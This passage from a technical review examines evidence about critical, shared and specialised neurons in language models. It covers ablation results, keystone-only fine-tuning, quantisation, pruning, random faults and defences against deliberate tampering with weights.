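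where *z*ᵢ is the unit's activation on each version of the prompt and 𝓛 is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. A unit ranks high only if its activation differs between "keys" and "key" and the choice of verb depends on that activation. After adding up the scores over all pairs in a task, the researchers kept the top 0.1 percent of units. That came to 1,311 units in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

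They then took the top units for one task and disturbed them while the model worked on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Instead of writing in zeros, they used the values that the units would have had on the alternative version of the second task. So the units found with "keys" and "key" might receive, during the sum 132 − 129, the values they take during 130 − 129. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they repeated the experiment with zeros. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

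| Domain of the disturbed units | Same domain, values swapped | Other domains, values swapped | Same domain, zeroed (one model) | Other domains, zeroed (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The language units were the most selective. Disturbing them lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant in the six-model experiment.

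Over all pairs, the average drop was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, that average would be about 19 points.

Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the units they had in common, the groups matched the four domains well, with an agreement score of 0.78 out of 1. Grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts' text was scored 0.39 at best. In GPT-2, a small, old model that can do the language tasks but hardly any of the reasoning tasks, the units separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but didn't separate those three from each other.

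For a comparison with keystone neurons, the figures for zeroing are the right ones, because a swapped-in value actively pushes the model towards the wrong answer. With zeros, the drop on other language tasks is 8.5 points. No domain came close to collapse, although 0.1 percent is a larger share than at least 15 of the 19 keystone sets make up in their models. (The two shares have different bases, since one counts only hidden units and the other also counts attention neurons.)

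The comparison is more direct for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Qin and colleagues also studied. They raised its perplexity more than tenfold by removing 45 neurons. When Han and colleagues zeroed 1,769 hidden units, accuracy in other domains fell by less than one point. In a separate demonstration, they zeroed the top 5 percent of units for a domain, about 88,000, and asked the model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when they zeroed its language units, and it wrote fluently but drew wrong conclusions when they zeroed its physical-reasoning units.

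This result covers only one question, and the researchers zeroed the units "during generation", which may have left the prompt's tokens untouched. If so, any massive activation at the first token survived. Still, the model wrote readable paragraphs without 88,000 hidden units, so removing a large number of neurons isn't enough by itself to break it.

### Why the searches find different neurons

Suppose that six neurons have these average activations on four tasks:

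| Neuron | Grammar | Arithmetic | Code | Chinese | Highest value minus the average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 41 | 39 | 40 | 1.3 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 13 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last column is a simple measure of selectivity. A researcher looking for specialized neurons would rank them by it and pick C, E, B and D. Neuron A has by far the largest activations, but it ranks second to last, just above a neuron that is weak on every task. A researcher who takes the two most active neurons for each task and keeps those on all four lists, as Ji and colleagues do, would get only A.

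So each search excludes, almost by design, the neurons the other is meant to find. Finding specialist neurons doesn't rule out neurons that the model needs for everything, and a collapse after removing A wouldn't show that B to E are unimportant.

The score that Han and colleagues use produces the same result, but it compares two versions of a prompt instead of different tasks. A unit with an activation of 40 after both "keys" and "key" gets a score of zero, even if the model would fail badly without it. Swapping the two activations wouldn't reveal the unit's importance either, because they are identical.

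Neurons that write a massive activation at the first token are even harder to detect. Both example prompts begin with "The", and a token can't receive information from later ones, so every activation at that position is the same in both prompts. The scores also come only from the last token. Swapping such a neuron's values between the prompts could therefore leave the model unharmed, even though zeroing the neuron at every token might ruin it.

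Some units ranked high in several domains. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the sets for two tasks from different domains had an average overlap of 2.6 percent, measured as shared units divided by all units in either set. This is about 90 shared units, compared with about two expected by chance. These units were among those zeroed in the cross-domain experiments, which barely reduced the model's performance. A unit can therefore be useful for two unrelated tasks without being essential to the model.

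### Neurons shared across languages

Researchers were looking for shared neurons before anyone reported keystone neurons. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave several models the same questions in ten languages. For each question, they sorted the feed-forward neurons by the number of languages in which the neuron was active at the last token, with "active" meaning an activation above zero. They then zeroed each group in BLOOMZ-7B and measured accuracy on XNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

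| Neurons set to zero | Share of neurons (%) | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.8 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| Active in all ten languages | 9.85 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Active in some languages | 10.30 | 52.9 | 40.4 | 36.1 |
| Active in one language | 3.12 | 53.7 | 41.7 | 35.3 |
| Active in no language | 76.73 | 36.6 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| Random | 15 | 53.1 | 41.8 | 33.8 |

The fully shared neurons clearly matter most, but they are very different from a keystone set. They make up a tenth of the feed-forward neurons and, by the shares in the table, at least 42 percent of the neurons active in any one language, so zeroing them switches off much of what the feed-forward blocks are doing. The random group is a weak control, since about three quarters of its neurons would be inactive anyway.

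The shared group isn't fixed either. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron stayed in the same group for every question. This contradicted the assumption in earlier work that each neuron is permanently either language-specific or shared. The finding doesn't rule out keystone neurons, because a few dozen always-active neurons would still count as "almost none".

A later study used fixed sets and found something closer to a collapse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared two groups of neurons in 20 models, using 1,000 sentences in each of six languages. They counted a neuron as related to a language if removing it changed the model's output by more than a set amount for every sentence in that language. They called neurons related to all six languages "shared", and a language's other related neurons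 "exclusive" to it. By this definition, a neuron related to five languages still counts as exclusive to each of the five. Each group made up roughly 0.3 percent of a model's neurons.

In one study, removing shared or exclusive neurons did similar damage per neuron in older models, such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series. In newer models, such as Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones. Removing equal numbers of random neurons changed little.

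Chen and colleagues infer that the shared neurons have come to support abstract thought that doesn't depend on any language, which goes well beyond the evidence. A neuron that helps produce a massive activation would affect every sentence in every language, so it would pass their test even if it had nothing to do with reasoning. The study also isn't independent confirmation of keystone neurons, because it shares three authors with the keystone paper.

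Evidence is patchier for neurons specific to a single language than for neurons specific to a broad domain. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied a common selection method to 11 programming languages and English, and found that switching off a language's "specific" neurons did not always harm that language most. In CodeLlama 7B, the method clearly worked only for English. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used the XWinograd benchmark to pick neurons, but amplifying them didn't improve scores on that benchmark. The researchers suspect that it contained too little text to find the right neurons. *CRANE* (2026), another study of language-specific neurons, covers three languages and one model family, and lists coarse masking among its limitations.

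### Seventeen neurons that are "always on"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started without any list of tasks. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and scored each hidden unit at the last token:

$$a_{\ell j} = \left| h_{\ell j}\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_{\ell j}} \right|$$

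Here *h* is the activation of unit *j* in layer ℓ, and *ŷ* is the model's most probable next token. For each prompt, the researchers kept the five highest-scoring units in every layer. They linked units that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and a clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into "communities" of at most 128 units.

One community of six units, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions are identical to those of the intact model and grows as they move away. With the six units zeroed, the median was 4.99. They also did the reverse, zeroing all but ten of the 86,016 units in those six layers. The median was then 0.053, so the predictions barely changed.

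Six of the ten units they kept made up the community, and the other four were units they call "always on". The model has 17 always-on units, which are those that rank among the top five in their layer on more than 20 percent of prompts. The name is generous, since a unit can qualify even if it is missing from the top five on almost 80 percent of prompts. But 20 percent is still nearly 600 times the rate expected if the top five were chosen at random, which is about 0.035 percent.

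The researchers take the always-on units out of the communities after clustering, but leave them on when they zero the rest of a layer to test a community. They don't explain why; a likely reason is that these units affect many predictions, so zeroing them would do damage unrelated to the community. A failed prediction could then mean either that the community wasn't enough or that the model had lost units it uses on many prompts.

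The four always-on units alone aren't enough for the model to predict the right word. When Shilov and colleagues zeroed everything else in the six layers, including the community, the median divergence was 3.15. But they never zeroed only the always-on units, so it isn't known whether the model can work without them.

This makes them promising but incomplete evidence for a shared set. A separate team, using a different score and millions of varied prompts, found 17 units with unusually broad importance. The model also has a known keystone set of 30 neurons, but neither team reports whether the two sets overlap. Even if all 30 were hidden units, random sets of these sizes would overlap only about once in 900 tries. An overlap would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance, though it might show only that both scores favour large activations. Zeroing the 17 units and running the usual benchmarks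 would be more informative.

If the always-on units turn out to be keystone neurons, that would favour the steady-signal explanation. Shilov and colleagues score units and set them to zero only at the last token, so these units' rank can't come from what they do at the start of the text.

The effect in the invented table also appears in real data. In a smaller run with one million prompts, they ranked units by activation alone. The resulting communities explained part of the prediction on 2.7 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the score that includes the gradient and 2.9 percent for communities with randomly shuffled members. Lists of the most active units probably contain many of the same units whatever the prompt, so they reveal very little about what distinguishes any one prompt.

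Some communities also have backup neurons, as critical sets do. Removing any one of the six units for "an" had almost no effect, while removing the three most important raised the average divergence from 0.06 to 2.20. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single unit raised it from 0.05 to 7.37. Many predictions may not depend on small groups at all. With the full set of prompts, the communities accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 percent of new prompts.

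### Does an always-active neuron serve every ability?

A neuron that is active in every task could matter in two ways. It might carry information that grammar, arithmetic and factual recall all use. Or it might only provide a condition that the later layers need, much as a steady voltage lets a circuit work without being part of any calculation. In the second case, removing the neuron could leave the model's abilities intact but unusable.

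Benchmark scores of zero can't distinguish between the two, because they mostly reflect a failure to produce a readable answer. For example, guessing on the Turkish test, with three possible answers, would score about 33 percent. The intact BLOOMZ-7B scored 34.9, so it had almost no ability to lose on this test, yet zeroing the shared neurons lowered its score to 1.4. The missing points must have come from answers that the damaged model could no longer give in an acceptable form.

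Specialised and critical neurons differ in the kind of damage their removal causes. Removing specialised neurons produces recognisable errors, such as bad grammar in an answer whose physics is correct. When Qin and colleagues removed critical neurons, the models printed rows of backslashes or repeated fragments of words. That looks more like the loss of something all skills depend on than the loss of many separate skills. Results from the two Llama 2 models support this view, because the models need their massive activations only as constants.

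The evidence is mixed on whether keystone neurons carry information about the text. Replacing their activations with constants still broke the model, but the constants may also have overwritten important values in the prompt. The always-on units don't settle the question either, because the score used to rank them multiplies the activation by the gradient, so a unit with a large constant activation can rank high without carrying any information about the text.

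The swapping method of Han and colleagues could be a clearer test than copying values from an unrelated question, because values from a nearly identical prompt should fit the model's other activations. If the keystone neurons carry information that decides the answer, swapping their values should shift the model towards the alternative answer. If zeroing a set does great damage but swapping its values does none, the set would be supplying something the model needs to function rather than information that decides the answer.

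Some of this evidence may already exist. Han and colleagues computed a score for every hidden unit in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and Qin and colleagues identified critical neurons in both models. Low scores for the hidden units that feed those neurons would suggest that they carry little task-specific information at the last token.

Weakening the neurons gradually would be another way to tell whether they contribute to each computation or maintain a condition that all computations need. If they contribute to each computation, some abilities should decline sooner than others, whereas losing a shared condition should make all of them decline at about the same point. Ji and colleagues published only a weighted average across benchmarks for their scaling experiment. Separate curves for each benchmark could show which happens, although mathematics might fail first simply because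 its answers are longer.

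## Can these neurons be used to fine-tune, compress or protect a model?

If a few neurons influence everything a model does, changing only those neurons might improve it with little computation. Ji and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on examples of one task). They report that training only the keystone neurons gave better results than training all the weights. This evidence is weaker than it looks, mainly because training all the weights went badly wrong in one of their two models.

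### Training 90 neurons

The fine-tuning experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and, in separate runs, on 10,000 examples from WildGuard, a collection of prompts with human safety judgements. The WildGuard task teaches a model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, so it doesn't test whether the model itself behaves more safely.

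Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient for every weight, and an optimizer called AdamW then uses the gradients to change the weights. For keystone-only tuning, Ji and colleagues insert a mask between these two steps:

$$g_{ij} \leftarrow m_{ij}\, g_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the weight belongs to a keystone neuron} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each keystone neuron in the larger model is a row or column of 4,096 weights (assuming that neurons in the down-projection are inputs). The 90 neurons therefore have 368,640 weights, or about 0.005 percent of eight billion. Everything else was the same for both methods, including the learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which sets the size of each change, and the 625 training steps. These are the accuracies in percent:

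| Test | 8B, before | 8B, all weights | 8B, keystone only | 1B, before | 1B, all weights | 1B, keystone only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6 | 31.4 | 51.2 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.40 | 70.05 | 84.31 | 29.26 | 45.03 | 50.27 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.59 | 8.15 | 16.74 | 3.85 | 5.33 | 6.96 |
| MMLU | 70.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| MGSM | 77.2 | 60.8 | 76.6 | 32.2 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
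| EvalPlus | 53.2 | 32.2 | 55.0 | 24.6 | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| WildGuard (separate runs) | 71.45 | 75.65 | 82.82 | 52.03 | 69.22 | 73.40 |

The 8-billion-parameter model shows no clear improvement in mathematics. It solved eight more of the 500 problems in MATH500, 12 more of the 1,319 in GSM8K and one more of the 675 in OlympiadBench. The MATH500 gain of 1.6 points is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 2.2 points. The untouched model's MGSM score also differs by two points between the masking experiment (79.2) and this one (77.2).

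The other gains are too large to be sampling error, but some of them may come from learning the answer format. Ji and colleagues grade only the expression the model puts inside a LaTeX box, and every training example ends with such a box. Before training, the smaller model scored 29.3 percent on GSM8K, which is in English, and 32.2 percent on MGSM, which has the same kind of problem translated into other languages. Small models usually do worse in other languages, so this model may have lost points on GSM8K for answers without a box. Missing boxes could also explain its score of 52 percent on WildGuard, a test with two possible labels. Counting the answers without a readable box before and after training would show how much of the gain is due to format.

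The smaller model solved 69 more GSM8K problems after keystone-only tuning than after full tuning. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably a real difference between those two trained models. But each setting has only one score, and a second training run with the examples in a different order might narrow or reverse the gap.

### A poor baseline

Full fine-tuning lowered the larger model's score on MATH500 by 18 points, even though the model was training on that kind of problem. Fine-tuning often damages abilities other than the one being trained. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it lowered general capability scores by 33.2 points on average, but in one of the experiments it raised accuracy in mathematics, the target skill, from 40.6 to 65.0 percent. When fine-tuning harms the target skill too, the training recipe is probably at fault.

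The worked solutions may be part of the problem. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training a model on text written by a different model can damage its capabilities, and that mixing in some of the trained model's own outputs helps to preserve them. A capable model may have more to lose from imitating solutions it didn't write, which would fit the contrast between the two Llama models. Going by size alone, we would expect the opposite, because *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) compared five models with at most a billion parameters and found that full tuning on mathematics did the most harm to those under 300 million.

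Training few weights can still damage a model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each weight matrix, adding their product to it. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found that plain LoRA badly degraded their models even after short training on small datasets. The damage almost disappeared when they penalised departures from the original model's predictions and mixed in text similar to its pretraining data. Full fine-tuning with these two additions would be a much fairer baseline for the keystone method.

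Ji and colleagues also leave out three cheaper comparisons:

- Full tuning at a lower learning rate would show whether 2 × 10⁻⁵ was simply too high for the larger model.
- Training 90 random neurons would show whether the choice of neurons matters, or only their number.
- LoRA with a similar number of trainable weights would show whether the method improves on what people already use.

The second comparison matters most for any claim about keystone neurons. If random neurons worked equally well, the benefit would come from leaving 99.995 percent of the model unchanged.

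### An average change of 5 × 10⁻⁸

Ji and colleagues measured how much training on mathematics changed the weights. In the larger model, the keystone weights changed by an average of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ with full tuning and 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ with keystone-only tuning, a difference of over 5,000 times. The researchers interpret this as "small, structured recalibrations". But the keystone-only average is so small that it probably doesn't describe the trained weights at all.

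Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps eight significant bits. Near 0.01, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so a stored weight of that size either stays the same or changes by at least that much. An average change of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would mean that about 300 of the 368,640 weights, or one in 1,200, had changed. So few changes would be very unusual for this kind of training, which typically leaves only 0.6 to 18.8 percent of bfloat16 weights unchanged, according to *The Path Not Taken* (2025).

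Rounding can erase much of a model's training. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) studied this effect in models that control robots. If the training program keeps the weights only in bfloat16, any single change smaller than 1/512 of a weight disappears. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 79 to 99 percent of the changes were lost. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, where small changes can accumulate until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 version (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026). In one of Singh's comparisons, the 32-bit copy raised success on robot tasks from 89.0 to 97.7 percent, and from 5.1 to 80.9 percent at a learning rate ten times lower.

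A 32-bit copy of the weights could record an average change of 5 × 10⁻⁸, but that wouldn't explain why the change was so small. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so the steps don't shrink just because a gradient is small. Full tuning moved the keystone weights by 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ with the same learning rate and number of steps, and freezing the other weights should not make the keystone weights move thousands of times less.

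A more likely explanation is that the average includes frozen weights. Ji and colleagues describe the measurement as covering keystone and non-keystone "blocks", and elsewhere they use "block" for a whole matrix in one layer. The six types of matrix they search contain 5.10 billion weights in the larger model. If the trained weights moved as far as in full tuning and all the others stayed put, the average over these matrices would be

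$$\frac{368{,}640}{5.10 \times 10^{9}} \times 2.7 \times 10^{-4} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{-8}$$

The average would be higher if it covered only the matrices that contain a keystone neuron, which are at most 90 of the 192. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, close to the published 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. If this is right, the trained weights moved about as far as they do in ordinary fine-tuning, and the average is tiny mainly because so few weights were trained. Comparing the trained model with the original, weight by weight, would settle this.

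Masking the gradients alone doesn't fully freeze the other weights, because AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even when its gradient is zero. With the published settings, a frozen weight of 0.01 would lose about 6 × 10⁻⁷ over the whole run in 32-bit precision. That is more than ten times the change reported for the keystone weights, yet Ji and colleagues found practically no change outside them. Either they exempted the frozen weights from shrinking, or they trained in bfloat16 and rounding erased it. If they trained in bfloat16, the missing run at a lower learning rate would also need a 32-bit copy of the weights, or it might fail because of rounding.

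### Learning with 13 numbers

A model can improve with far fewer trainable numbers than 368,640, and they don't have to belong to special neurons. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed each weight matrix *W* according to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

Here *U*, Σ and *V* describe the strongest directions of *W* itself, and the *P*ᵢ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*ᵢ, which many matrices can share. Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K. Training 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, as Ji and colleagues do, raised it to only 83 percent. The researchers also tried seven learning rates for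 each size of update and averaged over three runs, precautions missing from the keystone experiment.

Format may also account for some of this gain. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues give the same model a GSM8K score of 88.2 percent before training, a figure they take from another study, and 91.8 percent after training 13 numbers. A model that can score 88 percent without training has much less to learn than the starting score of 76 percent suggests.

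The form of a small update can matter as well as its size. *HyperAdapt* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples and reached 89.0 percent on GSM8K, while the smallest form of LoRA reached 75.7 percent with the same number of trainable parameters. On MATH500 the scores were close, at 64.0 and 62.6 percent. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that a method which edits a model's internal vectors did poorly on mathematics because the model began its solutions badly. Focusing the training on the opening of each solution improved the results. It is therefore plausible that keystone neurons are a good place for a small update, but a comparison with full tuning alone can't show this.

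*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* comes closest to the missing comparison. The researchers trained different small parts of OLMo-1B and tested it on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options:

| Trained weights | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65 |
| "Super weights" only | 4,096 | 26.30 |
| The same, with their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.59 |
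| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18 |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77 |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88 |

Training the supposedly most important weights reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while training random weights in the same matrices improved it slightly. This is probably because large, isolated changes upset a balance the rest of the model depends on. When the researchers trained only the important weights, more than a third of them changed by over 10 percent. A lower learning rate might have prevented the problem, but every run used 10⁻⁴.

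The table provides limited evidence. The random result comes from a single run, and LoRA on the attention matrices averaged only 62.7 percent in another set of runs. The paper also gives two accounts of how the researchers chose the weights. The methods section describes a ranking by size, whereas the limitations section refers to the positions that Yu and colleagues found by looking for activation spikes. Yu and colleagues list only two such positions for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 4,096 weights must be large ones that nobody has shown to be critical. Keystone-only tuning changes whole rows and columns, which may be safer than changing scattered weights. Still, the result suggests that the parts whose removal breaks a model may be poor choices for fine-tuning.

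### Rounding a vector that contains a spike

Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Quantisation, the most common form, replaces 16-bit numbers with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. A simple 8-bit scheme divides every number in a group by a common step size and rounds to the nearest whole number:

$$q_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{127}$$

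Suppose that one activation is 1,000 and the others are around 1. The rounding step is then about 7.9, so every activation smaller than 3.9 becomes zero and only the spike survives. If an engineer instead clips all values at 10, the step shrinks to 0.08 and the ordinary activations survive, but the spike falls to 1 percent of its proper size. When Qin and colleagues scaled down the critical neurons in two 70-billion-parameter models, both models had already broken down at 30 percent of normal size.

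The obvious solution is to store the exceptional numbers in 16 bits and round only the rest. This can work for weights as well as activations. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which protecting 1 percent of the weights greatly reduced the quantisation error. Reducing this error doesn't guarantee a similar gain in accuracy, however, because an error in a critical channel can matter far more than the same error elsewhere.

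Compression could protect the keystone neurons by storing their 368,640 weights in 16 bits instead of 4, which would add only about half a megabyte to a 4-gigabyte model. Ji and colleagues propose compression schemes that preserve these neurons, but leave testing them to future work. A test would need a control that protects the same number of random neurons, and preferably another that protects only the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues identified.

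In one of the two existing scaling experiments, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct worked normally when Qin and colleagues reduced its critical neurons to 80 percent of their strength, so rounding errors of a few percent in those neurons should be harmless. In the other, modest changes to keystone neurons harmed the model, so those neurons might need more careful treatment. But rounding errors are partly random and can cancel out within a neuron's sum, whereas the scaling experiments changed all the neurons in the same direction.

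### Which weights can compression not remove?

Pruning compresses a model by deleting weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* shows how much can go wrong when it deletes the wrong ones. The researchers set the super weights found by Yu and colleagues to zero in five models:

| Model | Weights removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
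| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |

Keeping three weights in Llama-3-8B makes a difference of 56 percentage points. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5 percent of the questions correctly with a perplexity of 42,024. The test compares the probabilities of the given options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This is direct evidence that a model can lose nearly all its ability to predict text and keep much of its knowledge. In the other four models, accuracy fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the knowledge doesn't always survive in a usable form.

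The researchers also zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This had no effect, although the largest weights in the Qwen model were bigger than those in OLMo-1B. They conclude that super weights aren't universal. A safer conclusion is that size is a poor way to find them, because Qin and colleagues collapsed the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B by removing four neurons. A pruning program should therefore use activations as well as weights to choose what to delete.

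A third kind of compression replaces a matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps its strongest patterns and drops the rest. This can easily lose a single exceptionally large weight. For example, a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix of random weights with a typical size of 0.02 has patterns with strengths (singular values) between about 0.8 and 3.4. Adding one weight of 2 creates a pattern with a strength of about 2, in the middle of that range, so the approximation drops this pattern unless it keeps a large share of them.

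*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) examines the super weight in LLaMA 2 7B, which connects hidden unit 7890 to residual channel 2533, one of the two channels with massive activations. Restoring that weight took at least 1,500 of a possible 4,096 patterns. The result was much the same for a layer without a super weight, so the difficulty comes from approximating individual weights in general. Storing the super weight separately avoids the problem and requires only one number and its position.

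### Accidental faults

Computer memory occasionally corrupts a stored number. The results suggest that a model that depends on seven neurons out of millions is not very exposed to such errors when they hit at random. If the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are all outputs of the down-projection, they have about 200,000 of the model's 70 billion weights, so a fault in a random weight would hit one of these weights about once in 350,000 cases.

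A model would probably keep working even if a fault disabled one of its critical neurons, since Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still worked after losing any three of its four. Independent faults would very rarely disable all four. Models are less protected against losing a super weight, because zeroing a single one ruined Mistral-7B, but a random fault has only about a one in seven billion chance of hitting that weight.

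These experiments set neurons and weights to zero, but a memory fault can also make a number much larger. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a bfloat16 weight of 0.01 turns it into roughly 3 × 10³⁶. A weight that large could overwhelm the residual stream from almost anywhere in the model, even if its neuron is normally unimportant. Ablation studies therefore provide little evidence about the most dangerous kind of fault. To measure fault tolerance, researchers would have to corrupt random bits throughout a model and count how often it fails, then repeat the test with the critical neurons protected.

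### Deliberate tampering

Random placement does not protect a model from someone who knows which neurons matter. For this reason, Qin and colleagues present their work partly as a security warning. Related models share the same critical positions, so keeping a fine-tuned version private would not hide them if its parent is public.

The practical danger depends on access. A person who only types questions into a chatbot can't switch off its neurons. Someone who can change the model's weights or running code could already ruin it in many other ways, and a small change is only somewhat harder to spot than a large one. The collapse is also obvious at once, because the model prints backslashes. Damage that leaves the text fluent would be harder to notice. For example, an operator who checked only perplexity might have missed the failure of Qwen3-8B.

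### Defences

Qin and colleagues propose several defences but test none of them. Developers could build parallel pathways for important functions, penalise heavy dependence on a few neurons during training, and train the model with some neurons masked. To protect a model in use, they could limit who can modify it, log every change, set alarms for unusual activations and prepare a quick way to restore a clean copy.

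The measures for models in use look easier to adopt. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, would reveal any change to the stored weights, even if nobody knew which neurons are critical. It wouldn't catch errors that arise in memory while the model is running, but an operator could look for those by monitoring the massive activations. These hardly vary when a model is working normally, so a drop to half their usual size would stand out. This alarm would detect only one kind of failure, and it would need testing on unusual inputs to see how often it raises false alarms.

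Redundancy is harder to judge, because the models already have some. Adding four more backups to the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would protect against more accidental losses, but an informed attacker would remove all eight. A model that didn't need the shared signal would be safer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues have trained models without most of the spike, but they didn't test how well these models work when neurons are removed. The new designs might spread the dependence across more neurons or just move it to different ones.

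It is similarly uncertain whether masking neurons during training would protect a model. Random masking would almost never remove a whole critical set at once, so the model would not learn to work without one. The training program would have to search for the current critical set at regular intervals and mask those neurons together. The noise search takes little enough compute for this, but the model might come to depend on a different small set each time.
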